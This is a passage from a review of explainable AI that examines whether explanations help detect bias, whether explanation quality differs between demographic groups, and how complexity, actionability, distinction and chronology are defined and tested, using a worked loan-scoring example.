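|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
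| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted a visible tag when the model used it, but they also highlighted it when the model ignored it. For plain gradients on dogs, the match was even closer in the second case. Seeing the tag highlighted would therefore have given a tester little basis for deciding whether the model used it. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the tester knew about the cue.

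In the most realistic case, an auditor has only ordinary images, without the cue. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal models on such images. For bone age, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backprop, so most of the maps differed. But an auditor usually has no normal model for comparison, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

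*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from spurious and non-spurious models, using a score that applies to every type of explanation. It is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective even for unknown cues. If so, the explanations contain usable evidence, but extracting it still requires models with and without the cue.

Two other kinds of explanation did no better when the cue was unknown. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as "stripes". It detected the tag and the stripes when the user named them, and gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but it can't test for a concept the user hasn't thought of. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, and it helps only if the user already knows which images to inspect.

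These experiments tested only image models, and they used spurious cues rather than social groups. In a table of loan data, the columns have names, so an auditor can test each one as a proxy, although she could still miss a combination of harmless-looking columns. Tools that succeed with planted cues may also do worse in practice, as happened with those that Karvonen and colleagues tested on language models. An auditor can therefore test which features produce a disparity when she has a list of suspected features and access to the model, but much less reliably when she has to identify those features from the explanation.

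### Whether people notice unfair decisions

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some received explanations and others only the model's predictions. The researchers told one group, chosen at random, that the model might rely on spurious signals.

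Without this warning, the median rating of the spurious model was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with predictions alone. The explanations made people more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject the model. People who saw the ranking of training images also gave the normal model a median rating of 3, so the ranking didn't help them tell the two models apart. With the warning, the median rating of the spurious model fell to 2 among people who used TCAV, and no other group's median fell below 3.

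Research on unfair decisions often measures how fair people think a system is, rather than how fair it actually is. Deck and colleagues cite studies by Binns and colleagues and by Dodge and colleagues in which certain explanations helped people recognise unfairness, though the effect depended heavily on context. In work by Starke and colleagues, perceived fairness fell when explanations helped people understand that a distribution was biased. Shulner-Tal and colleagues found that people may consider a system fair when its output is favourable, whatever the style of explanation, with one exception. Deck and colleagues add that political ideology and self-interest affect these judgements, and that explanations based on feature importance may even make human decisions less fair.

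A useful study of whether explanations help people detect bias has to include both a biased and an unbiased model, because an explanation can lower perceived fairness without helping anyone detect a bias. Suppose an explanation raises the share of people who call the biased model unfair from 30% to 60%. If it has the same effect on the unbiased model, it has only made people more suspicious. The study therefore has to compare the two changes, just as Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from models that did and didn't use the tag.

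Relying on explanations from the organisation under scrutiny is also risky, because the organisation can make a biased model's explanations look harmless.

### Which fairness aims explanations can serve

To support its entry on detecting bias, *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* cites the mapping by Deck and colleagues. The mapping distinguishes eight aims and suggests what explanations could do for each:

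| Aim | What explanations could contribute |
|---|---|
| Fairness understanding | show developers existing inequalities and conflicts between metrics before they set a goal |
| Data fairness | find errors, imbalances and traces of past discrimination in the data |
| Formal fairness | point to features that drive a gap in a chosen metric |
| Perceived fairness | let people check whether a system matches their own idea of fairness |
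| Fairness with human oversight | help a reviewer overrule unfair outputs |
| Empowering fairness | help affected people contest a decision or obtain a better one |
| Long-term fairness | track how the system and its effects change after release |
| Informational fairness | give truthful, relevant information about all the other aims |

Only some of these aims concern detecting bias. A person can use a counterfactual explanation to get a loan next year without learning anything about how the bank treats other groups. The mapping also counts any information that helps people understand a system as explanation, including documentation and descriptive statistics. It lists descriptive statistics as the natural first step for both data fairness and formal fairness. Much of the promised benefit could therefore come from a table like the one for Groups 1 and 2 above, without LIME, SHAP or any other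 explanation method.

Deck and colleagues also make a more cautious claim than the one that cites them. They write that highlighting the use of sensitive features reveals little about fairness, and warn against reading explanations as "proofs" or "guarantees". *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, by contrast, calls fairness a notable exception among system properties because researchers have explored how explanations could demonstrate or certify it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) surveys explanations both as a possible source of bias and as a tool for diagnosing it. It maintains that explaining a model from its inputs and outputs alone can't reliably certify that the model is fair. The loan example supports the cautious view, because the decomposition located a gap that the auditor had already measured. If the auditor had measured the wrong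 output, they would have decomposed the wrong gap.

### Whether a disparity is wrongful

Even correctly identifying the route by which a gap arises doesn't show that anyone has been treated unjustly. Begley and colleagues discuss conditional demographic parity, a variant that requires equal outputs only among people who match on "resolving variables", the features that the auditor accepts as legitimate grounds for different treatment. The loan model's result depends on whether postcode is one of these, even though the model, data and decomposition stay the same. If it is, the model passes, because both groups average 0.55 inside the favoured postcode and 0.45 outside it. If it isn't, the gap of 0.06 remains.

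COMPAS raises the same problem with higher stakes. Deck and colleagues note that age and the number of previous crimes predict reoffending best but are highly correlated with race. If a decomposition attributed most of the gap in risk scores to previous crimes, some people would see this as a legitimate reason for the gap. Others would say that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods makes arrests for minor offences more likely there, so a person's record partly reflects where they were policed. Better data on policing could inform this dispute in a way that a more accurate attribution could not.

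It is also not always wrong to use a protected attribute. Deck and colleagues' survey gives the example of college admission tests, which richer students can afford to retake. If luck moves a score up or down by about 10 points, the better of two attempts will be 5.6 points higher on average than a single attempt by an equally able student. When access to retakes differs between groups, the same score indicates different levels of ability, and a model that knows the group can correct for this. A bias test that penalised every use of the protected attribute would penalise this correction. The survey also cites Binns's argument that ignoring protected attributes is fair only if group differences come from personal choices rather than structural injustice.

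*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* acknowledges that choosing between incompatible definitions of fairness requires normative reasoning. Once a legislature or regulator has made that choice and decided whether a lender may consider postcodes, an auditor can test the bank's model against those decisions. Until then, she can report that the model gives Group 2 lower scores and that the postcode accounts for the difference, but not that the difference is wrongful.

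## Whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people

A bank can treat two groups of applicants alike and still explain its decisions better to one of them. Explanations are homogeneous if their quality is the same for every group. To test this, one averages a quality score, such as a faithfulness or robustness metric, over the people in each group and compares the averages. Fairness metrics for models can't detect a difference in explanation quality because they measure only the model's decisions.

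In the earlier example, 80% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2 live in the favoured postcode. At a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves exactly the people who would repay, who are the half of each group with a steady income. Suppose the threshold used to be 0.6, and the bank still gives out the rule from that time: "We approve people who have a steady income and either savings or a home in the favoured postcode." This rule wrongly implies that the bank rejects people who have a steady income but neither savings nor a home in the favoured postcode. They make up 5% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2, so the rule's fidelity is 0.95 for Group 1 and 0.80 for Group 2.

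The outdated rule also makes the model look unfair. It implies that the bank approves 45% of Group 1 and 30% of Group 2, a gap of 15 percentage points that doesn't exist. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. When a simple model is used to explain a complex one, it misstates the demographic parity gap (the difference in approval rates between two groups) by the difference between the groups' average errors, counting wrong approvals as positive and wrong refusals as negative. Equal fidelity doesn't guarantee that the gap is stated correctly. A rule that wrongly approves 10% of one group and wrongly refuses 10% of the other has a fidelity of 0.90 for both, but it misstates the gap by 20 percentage points.

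### Two ways to express the gap

Balagopalan and colleagues define two measures:

largest shortfall = max over groups of (average score of everyone − average score of the group)

mean gap = average over all pairs of groups of |average score of one − average score of the other|

If two equally large groups have fidelity scores of 0.90 and 0.80, the average for everyone is 0.85. The largest shortfall is then 0.05 and the mean gap is 0.10. The two measures react differently to the size and number of groups:

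| Groups | Average for everyone | Largest shortfall | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.80, equally large | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 (90% of people) and 0.80 (10%) | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 (10% of people) and 0.80 (90%) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Four at 0.90 and one at 0.80, equally large | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The largest shortfall measures how far the published average overstates quality for the worst-served group. It is close to zero when that group is the majority, because the group then largely determines the average. The mean gap does not depend on group sizes, but one badly served group among many barely changes it.

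### The first measurements

Balagopalan and colleagues trained logistic regressions and neural networks on datasets of census incomes, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They explained each model with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of simple stand-in model, and measured fidelity mainly as the share of people for whom the explanation implied the same yes/no prediction as the model. LIME's fidelity for the worst-off group was between 0.1 and 21.4 percentage points below its overall fidelity, depending on the model and dataset. The 21.4-point gap came from the neural network for the bar exam, where they compared five racial groups.

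The group that gets the least faithful explanations can be the majority. For the neural network on census incomes, LIME's mean gap between the sexes was 20.6 points, but the largest shortfall was 6.9. With two groups, the shortfall equals the gap times the better-served group's share of the data. That share must have been about a third, which is roughly the share of women in this dataset, so men received the less faithful explanations.

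Much of a fidelity gap between groups may come from the metric. If a model refuses 95% of one group and 60% of another, an "explanation" that always predicts "refused" has a fidelity of 0.95 for the first group and 0.60 for the second, although it is equally uninformative for both. Balagopalan and colleagues also used AUROC, the probability that the explanation ranks a random person with a positive prediction above a random person with a negative one. The 20.6-point gap on census incomes shrank to 3.0 points by this measure.

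*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) compared six attribution methods on credit, school and reoffending data. It measured stability, consistency (whether a rerun gives the same explanation) and sparsity (how few features the explanation uses), as well as fidelity. Of 162 combinations of method, model, dataset and metric, 30 showed a significant gap between groups, when chance alone would produce about eight. The tests compared only five averages per group, so they may have missed smaller gaps. Half of the settings with a gap had it in only one metric, so finding no gap in stability, for example, doesn't rule out a gap in fidelity.

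The two studies' results for SHAP appear to conflict. Balagopalan and colleagues found no gap when SHAP used every feature, because its attributions then add up to the model's output, but they did find gaps when they limited the number of features. Dai and colleagues found that SHAP was among the methods most prone to gaps, with significant ones in 29.6% of its combinations. They measured fidelity by adding noise to all features outside SHAP's top five, or by comparing the top five with the model's largest weights, and SHAP can fail both tests while still reproducing every prediction.

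A difference in explanations between groups is not always a fault. Dai and colleagues point out that explanations may be longer for one group because the model uses more features for that group. Forcing the explanations to the same length would then make some of them less faithful.

### Gender gaps in explanations of language models

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) ran a much larger test on text. It used six attribution methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, versions of both that multiply the result by the input, LIME and SHAP. The models were TinyBERT, BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa-large and FairBERTa, which its developers trained on text with altered gender words to reduce bias. The largest model has about 355 million parameters, far fewer than current chatbots.

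The models classified three kinds of text:

- GECO consists of sentence pairs that differ only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". The task is to name the gender, either of the whole sentence or of its subject.
- Stereotypes, which the researchers generated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also has pairs that differ only in gender. The task is to say whether the sentence expresses a common stereotype.
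- COMPAS turns records about defendants into short texts, from which the model predicts reoffending. Men and women in these data differ in more than gender.

Dhaini and colleagues scored every explanation with seven metrics. Four measure faithfulness: comprehensiveness, sufficiency, and "soft" versions of both that blank out part of a word's internal representation instead of deleting the word. Sparsity and the Gini index measure complexity, meaning how far an attribution concentrates on a few words. Sensitivity, a version of max-sensitivity, measures robustness. They trained each model five times and tested whether the scores for male and female texts differed. The table shows how often they did:

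| Metric | GECO | Stereotypes | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | 87% | 72% | 63% |
| Soft versions | over 95% | under 20% | under 40% |
| Gini index | 70% | 68% | 65% |
| Sparsity | 50% | 40% | 57% |
| Sensitivity | 91% | 53% | 55% |

Of the 5,040 tests, 72.4% showed a significant gap. In 54.8%, the gap was significant and at least 0.2 standard deviations, which the study calls considerable. This is a low threshold. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a gap of 0.2 means that a random text from the better-scoring gender scores better than a random text from the other only 56% of the time.

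Differences in model accuracy between genders do not fully explain these gaps. On whole GECO sentences, BERT recognised 99.6% of male and 99.1% of female ones. To rule out bias learned from earlier training data, Dhaini and colleagues also trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on GECO alone, where the two sentences in each pair differ only in their gendered words. More than 80% of these runs still showed a significant gap. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the disparity.

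Even with balanced data, a model can treat the two genders differently. Suppose a classifier answers "female" whenever it detects a female word and "male" otherwise. It classifies both "She was late" and "He was late" correctly. Deleting "She" changes the answer, so an explanation that names this word gets the maximum comprehensiveness of 1. In the other sentence, deleting "He" or any other word leaves the answer unchanged, so no explanation can score above 0. This gap is the largest possible, and it comes from the model rather than the explanation method. A copy of the model trained with another random seed might detect male words instead, which would reverse the gap.

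Two of the results fit this account. For a given model, the different methods often favoured the same gender, which Dhaini and colleagues also take as a sign that the model determines the direction. For GPT-2 on GECO, some gaps varied so much between the five runs that their direction must have changed. In one case, the average gap was 0.29 standard deviations, with a spread of 3.90.

The explanation method still matters. When RoBERTa classified GECO sentences, plain gradients never showed a significant gap in complexity, while LIME and SHAP almost always did. Dhaini and colleagues also suggest that larger models may have smaller gaps, partly because RoBERTa had few on COMPAS, but that result is weak evidence about model size because RoBERTa gave every defendant the same prediction.

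### Gaps that appear when a language model writes the explanation

A gap between groups can arise when a language model turns attributions into a letter, even if the attributions are equally good for everyone. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain unfavourable predictions to loan applicants, employees, students and law school applicants, with 100 people in each dataset. The researchers gave each model the person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP values, then checked whether the text correctly stated the features' values, directions and order. This measures faithfulness to the SHAP values, which may themselves misdescribe the predictive model.

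They generated each text with the protected attributes visible, with them hidden, and with one swapped for another value. This design can separate the effect of a label such as "female" from that of everything else in a person's record.

In the employee data, having one to five years' experience always counted in a person's favour. GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated more experience as better. More women than men had this amount of experience (53% against 26%), and the model got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Explanations for younger employees had the same problem. Relabelling these employees as older made almost no difference, so the errors came from their work history rather than the age label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, the two most faithful models, showed no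 significant gaps in faithfulness between groups.

The race label did cause other gaps. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could see an applicant's race, 38% of its letters to non-white law school applicants and 12% of its letters to white applicants included a disclaimer that race or gender had played no role. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white lowered their rate to 10%. The letters were limited to 250 words, so the disclaimers left less room for reasons. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when race was visible, but 28.0% when it was hidden.

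### Reducing a gap, and what a small one means

Van den Bulck and colleagues recommend both using a more faithful language model, which removes the gaps in faithfulness between groups, and hiding protected attributes, which removes most of the other gaps. However, hiding these attributes can make explanations less accurate. In the employee data, GPT-4o mini stated 95.6% of feature values correctly for women with the protected attributes included, but only 84.2% with them hidden.

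Attempts to repair the explanation methods have had mixed success. Balagopalan and colleagues refitted LIME's simple models with extra weight on the examples those models had got wrong. This narrowed the AUROC gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, although gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. Giving the groups equal weight when fitting decision trees usually didn't help. They also tried making the model itself fairer, but on the bar exam data, whether this helped depended on the metric. It cut the tree's mean accuracy gap from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but the AUROC gap was 5.8 points before and 7.0 after.

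Making explanations worse for the better-served group can also close a gap. Scores of 0.80 for both groups leave no gap, but both groups would be better off with 0.90 and 0.85. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be better to choose the method with the highest fidelity for its worst-served group. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that its own proxy for faithfulness shows a small gap both when explanations are well grounded for every group and when they are equally generic for all.

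Scoring random attributions in the same way can help show whether a gap between groups comes from the explanation method. For the classifier that looks only for female words, deleting random words would also affect female sentences more than male ones, so even random attributions would produce a gap. If a method's gap is no larger than the gap for random attributions, there is little reason to think the method causes it.

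It is also unclear how much harm a given gap does. Dai and colleagues imagine a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on the hospital's name. If its explanations reveal this for men but cite fever and heart rate for women, doctors will correct the model's mistakes only for the men. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer and found that larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences between men and women in how often the officer decided correctly. But they took the effect of explanations on decisions from experiments on a different task, so the simulation assumes that explanations would affect real admissions officers in the same way. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that even equal attributions across groups don't ensure that all groups can understand and act on their explanations.

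## Properties with definitions but incomplete tests: complexity, actionability, distinction and chronology

Someone who wants to act on an explanation needs one that is short enough to use and names something she can change. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* calls these properties complexity and actionability. It also lists distinction, which concerns separating the factors behind a result, and chronology, a preference for recent causes. All four properties meet some of the paper's criteria (a clear definition, a formal expression, an algorithm and a metric), but none meets them all.

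### Complexity: measures of size

According to the paper, an explanation should minimise structural complexity and cognitive burden while preserving essential information. Most formulas measure only structural complexity. The simplest one counts the features with a non-zero attribution. Bhatt and colleagues also take into account how evenly the attribution is spread. They divide each attribution's absolute value by the sum of all the absolute values, which gives shares p that add up to 1, and compute their entropy:

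entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … )

The Shapley attribution (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) has shares of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so its entropy is 0.32 + 0.36 + 0.28 = 0.96. The maximum for three features is ln 3, or 1.10, reached when all shares are equal. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that process documents, divides the entropy by its maximum so that explanations with different numbers of features can be compared.

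The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, runs in the opposite direction and is higher when attributions are more concentrated. *Smaller is Better* (2025) uses it to score saliency maps and gives 1 as the value for a map with a single non-zero feature. But its formula reaches at most 1 − 1/d for d features, which is 0.67 for three features.

| Attribution for the approved applicant | Features used | Entropy | Entropy / maximum | Gini index |
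|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit to all three | 3 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Shapley, baseline (0,0,0) | 3 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Shapley, baseline (1,0,0) | 2 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Everything to the postcode | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

The explanation in the last row has the best score on every measure but is wrong about the model, so complexity, like robustness, needs to be measured together with faithfulness.

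Effective complexity, which Subhash and colleagues include in their survey, combines the two. It is the smallest number of top-ranked features we must hold fixed to keep the model's output from changing by more than some tolerance when the others vary. If we fix only our applicant's income and let savings and postcode take all their values equally often, the mean squared change in her score is 0.065. Fixing savings as well reduces it to 0.005. The effective complexity is therefore 1 with a tolerance of 0.1, 2 with 0.01, and 3 with 0.001.

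For rules, the survey lists counts of rules, conditions and repeated terms. The bank's old policy at a threshold of 0.6 has two rules and four conditions when written as "approve if income and savings; approve if income and postcode", but one rule and three conditions when written as "approve if income and either savings or postcode". Both versions describe the same decisions, so these counts partly measure how someone chose to phrase the policy.

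### Whether size tracks the reader's effort

Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the cognitive effort of understanding an explanation, but they acknowledge that the computational definitions essentially measure size. They also warn that entropy may not match how people think of complexity. If one feature has a share of 0.91 and nine others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.50, about half that of our three-feature attribution. The lower entropy makes sense for a reader who looks only at the largest share, but a reader who checks every feature has ten to read instead of three.

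A simple explanation can also be wrong. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) found that complexity metrics for satellite and aerial images were unreliable for classes that cover a large area. If a forest fills 80 of an image's 100 cells and the model uses those 80 equally, a correct map has an entropy of ln 80, or 4.38. A map that gave equal weight to only five of those cells would score 1.61 and look much simpler, but it would omit most of what the model used.

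Experiments with people give some support for limiting the size of explanations. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a user study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which the largest group of participants preferred explanations with fewer than 16 concepts, but accuracy was highest with at most 8. People may therefore prefer longer explanations than they can use well.

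*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) tested two ways of simplifying an explanation. The first removes details that make no difference among the cases being compared, such as spiky leaves when every flower has them. The second combines values that lead to the same result, so that "water" becomes "water or mud". Participants saw two explained examples of each of three kinds of plant or mushroom, then classified six new specimens without explanations. The paper reports 99 participants, but its four groups add up to 97.

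Grouping raised accuracy compared with the full explanations, whether or not the researchers also removed details. Removal alone didn't raise it significantly. The evidence for grouping is modest, because the two p-values were 0.009 and 0.016, and a strict correction for comparing six pairs of groups would require values below 0.0083. If the effect is real, measures of size such as word count and condition count would not predict it, because "water or mud" is longer than "water" and still counts as one condition.

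The paper concludes that removal reduces cognitive effort, but the 15 people who got removal alone did not answer significantly faster than the group with full explanations. Only the group with both changes did. The researchers also timed participants as they classified new specimens, not as they read the explanations, so the result shows how easily people applied what they had learned. Participants' ratings of the explanations' usefulness didn't differ between groups, so ratings alone would not have revealed any benefit.

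In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared mathematical metrics for saliency maps, including complexity, with how well 166 people could judge an image classifier. They expected concise maps to be easier to understand. Guided Backprop scored best on the metrics overall, but GradCAM helped people most. Some metrics were associated with people's performance, often in a counterintuitive direction.

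Complexity therefore passes all four criteria if it means size, which *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* proposes limiting with a sparsity constraint. If it means effort, it fails the fourth, because no formula has been shown to predict a particular reader's effort. The acceptable amount of effort also depends on the use. Subhash and colleagues note that a scientist studying proteins may gladly spend far longer on an explanation than a loan applicant.

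### Actionability: the cheapest change that works

For a refused applicant, the usual formal version of actionability is algorithmic recourse. It looks for the cheapest feasible change that would reverse the decision:

minimise cost(x, x′) over all feasible x′ with f(x′) ≥ threshold

Here x describes the applicant now and x′ describes her after the change. The word "feasible" distinguishes recourse from an ordinary counterfactual explanation, which might involve a change she can't make, such as becoming ten years younger.

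An applicant with no steady income and no savings who lives in the favoured postcode, (0,0,1), scores 0.3, below the bank's approval threshold of 0.5.

| Change | New score | Margin over the threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.4 | −0.1 | refused |
| Steady income | 0.6 | 0.1 | approved |
| Steady income and savings | 0.9 | 0.4 | approved |

The formula's advice is to have a steady income. Anyone with access to the model can confirm that this works by changing the input and running the model again. Subhash and colleagues list as a basic requirement for such advice that the output should change if the person acts on the listed features. A list that included only savings would not meet this requirement.

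The cost function is harder to get right. It doesn't matter for this applicant, because nobody without an income can score above 0.4. But it does matter for someone who has only an income when the threshold is 0.6. Savings would raise her score from 0.5 to 0.8, and a move to the favoured postcode would raise it to 0.6. Each is a single change, so a cost function that counts changes ranks them equally. A tenant whose lease is ending may find it easier to move, while a homeowner may find it easier to save. The bank's file doesn't record how hard each change would be, and an average over all applicants could be wrong for both people. Feasibility also depends on the person, and "get a steady income" may be impossible for someone who left work to look after a parent.

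The formula also assumes that each feature can change without affecting the others, when changing one may change another. If the only steady job our first applicant can find requires her to leave the favoured postcode, she will score 0.5 instead of 0.6, which is just enough for approval. If the threshold were 0.6, the bank would have told her that a steady job was enough and then refused her. A steady income may also let her build up savings and reach 0.9. To predict which will happen, the bank needs a causal model of applicants' lives, because its loan formula describes only its own decisions.

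Finally, finding a job takes time, and the bank may change its model in the meantime. If it raises the threshold to 0.7, a steady income will no longer be enough, but income and savings together still will be. Advice that still works after the model changes can therefore require more of the applicant. A tester can estimate the risk that advice will stop working by retraining the model on different samples of the data and counting how often the advice still works, but this can't predict a change in the bank's policy. A written promise to honour the advice for a year would protect the applicant better than a more elaborate formula.

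To test whether the advice helps people, the bank would have to track what happens to them. It could randomly send some refused applicants the advice and others a standard letter, then compare how many in each group get a loan within a year. If the advice raised the share from 20% to 30%, about 300 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result would reflect the costs, side effects and model changes that the formula leaves out, but it would measure only the average benefit and would not show whether the advice was feasible for a given person.

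*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* proposes a different kind of test, "predefined intervention protocols". It cites two works for this, one on training agents from human preferences and the other on concept bottleneck models. These models first predict concepts that people can name and then compute the output from them, so an expert can correct a wrong concept and see the output change. This suits the paper's own case, a person overseeing an AI system, better than that of a loan applicant, who can't correct anything inside the bank's model. The paper's definition of actionability covers changes to inputs, workflows, thresholds and model configurations. An applicant controls some of the inputs and only the bank controls the rest, so an explanation can be actionable for one but not the other. Actionability has a formula and algorithms for each role, but its metrics establish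 only that a change would work on the current model.

### Distinction: three properties under one name

The paper gives "discrimination" and "disentanglement" as other names for distinction. Under its definition, explanations should present the reasoning behind a result, which can help people find the source of the discrimination and address it. Its proposed research tasks later include methods that clearly separate relevant from irrelevant factors. The paper therefore groups three different properties under one term.

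Disentanglement is the most technical. A neural network turns its input into internal numbers, and this representation is disentangled if each number corresponds to one factor of interest. Suppose a network for a simpler loan score, 0.3 × income + 0.1 × postcode, stores two numbers:

u = income + postcode

v = income − postcode

The numbers u and v contain the same information as income and postcode, since income is (u + v)/2 and postcode is (u − v)/2. The score is 0.2u + 0.1v. For an applicant with an income and the favoured postcode, u is 2 and v is 0, so an attribution with a baseline of zero assigns 0.4 to u and 0 to v. This is correct, but it doesn't show the applicant how much of her score came from her postcode.

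One test for disentanglement is to change one factor at a time and count how many of the network's internal numbers change. In this example, each factor changes both numbers, whereas in a disentangled network each would change only one. The tester has to know the factors in advance, which is easy with generated data and hard with photographs. The data alone may not reveal them. If two factors are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, their sum and difference are also independent and normally distributed with equal spread, so the distribution doesn't show which pair is the original factors.

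Subhash and colleagues describe a metric called non-sensitivity, which tests whether an explanation separates relevant from irrelevant factors. It counts the features that either have zero attribution but affect the model's output, or have nonzero attribution but don't affect it. If the loan file listed the applicant's sex and the model ignored it, but an explanation gave it an attribution of 0.05, that would add 1 to the count. The test is exact for a small model, but it penalizes a trivial attribution to an irrelevant feature as much as a large one.

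The remaining property, finding the source of discrimination, is the same problem as bias detection. Neither of these tests solves it, because even a perfectly disentangled network can use the postcode in a way that disadvantages one group.

According to the paper, distinction has formulas and evaluation methods, but algorithms that implement it in explainable AI remain underdeveloped. For the definition, the paper cites a 2024 journal article on representation learning from a causal perspective, which is a reasonable source for disentanglement. The classification table cites two other works, one on monitoring individual fairness and one on detecting manipulated software. The claim about algorithms is harder to assess, because the paper cites *Disentangled sparsity networks for explainable AI* for achieving low complexity, so its own bibliography includes at least one attempt at an implementation.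 The more basic problem is with the first criterion, a clear definition, because a method could succeed at one of the three properties and fail at the others.

### Chronology: recent causes and correct order

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) illustrates chronology with someone whose loan application is rejected because they have three existing loans. Repaying any one of them would have changed the outcome, so each is a sufficient explanation. The most recent loan is supposed to seem the most natural reason. If the loans have dates, software can apply this rule by sorting them by date.

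But people don't always prefer the most recent cause. *Explainable AI* (2017) reports that they generally favour causes close to the event, but prefer an earlier cause if it is a human action or an abnormal event. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review, describes an experiment by Girotto and colleagues about a Mr Bianchi, who comes home late after four events. One was his own decision to stop at a bar, and the others, such as abnormal traffic, were outside his control. When asked which event to undo, participants overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence.

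Some evidence even points the other way. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) discusses a criterion that favours one cause over another if, once we know the first, the second doesn't help us predict the outcome. Suppose an applicant's employer closed, she lost her income, and the bank refused her. Once we know that she has no income, the closure doesn't help us predict the refusal, so in a chain like this the criterion always selects the later cause. The paper cites three studies in which people preferred the earlier cause. The applicant might well find the closure a more useful explanation, since it tells her that the refusal had nothing to do with how she managed her money.

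The right rule also depends on how the causes combine. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) uses a template in which an event is a cause because it was the earliest of several events that were each enough to produce the outcome. Yet in one of its generated explanations, stepping on a slippery patch is more responsible than other events because it came later. In the loan example, the refusal required all three loans. If a single loan had been enough, the first would already have ruled out a new loan, and repaying the latest would not have helped.

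*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* supports its entry on chronology with a two-page paper from 2019 about explaining decision trees with counterfactuals. That is a narrow basis for saying the property has been sufficiently analysed. In its case on human oversight, *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap* also uses "chronological" in a second sense, to describe information that is consistent over time and supports causal inference. An explanation can be chronological in this second sense and still cite the oldest cause.

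Newer work has made more progress on this second sense. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025) adds time steps to an existing method for causal explanations, so that an explanation can trace an outcome to causes with delayed as well as immediate effects. The extended method builds a tree of causes and records the time step of each. The researchers' synthetic dataset has 10,000 records with 50 time steps each. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* describes implementations of this kind as largely absent, but this one relies on a model of the causal relations, which someone has to supply or learn from data.

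*Put the World Back* (2026) proposes checks on the reasoning that a language model writes about data recorded over time. Causes must have earlier timestamps than their effects, regardless of the order in which the text mentions them. The delay between them must also fit a plausible mechanism, which can't be judged from the order of events alone. If an applicant lost her job in March and missed a payment in April, these checks would reject the claim that the missed payment caused the job loss. They would accept the claim that both events led to the refusal of her application in June, even if the bank's model had used neither.

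## Properties without an agreed procedure: understandability, context, effectiveness and trust

Software can check whether the causes in an explanation come in the right order, but not whether the applicant understood them. In its case on human oversight, *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* judges that understandability, contextualisation (fitting an explanation to its situation) and effectiveness lack precise definitions, so it is unclear how to formalise or test them. In the legal audit, the paper calls faithfulness and three other properties testable, but it also makes understandability a precondition for everything the auditor has to establish about the AI system. The audit therefore depends on a property that the paper itself considers imprecisely defined.

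The paper's classification table has the same problem. It links effectiveness to all 14 of its categories, from the AI system to institutions, which does little to narrow the term's meaning. For contextualisation, it cites only the two-page paper on decision trees that it also cites for chronology.

### Why the model and the explanation are not enough

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that contributes to a person's understanding of something. The person represents a target group, and the explanation has a context and a goal. Under this definition, "your income was not steady" can be an explanation for a refused applicant who wants to know what went wrong, but not for an auditor who wants to know whether the postcode term disadvantages Group 2. As with the availability of explanations, a formula that uses only the model,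 the input and the sentence can't distinguish the two cases.

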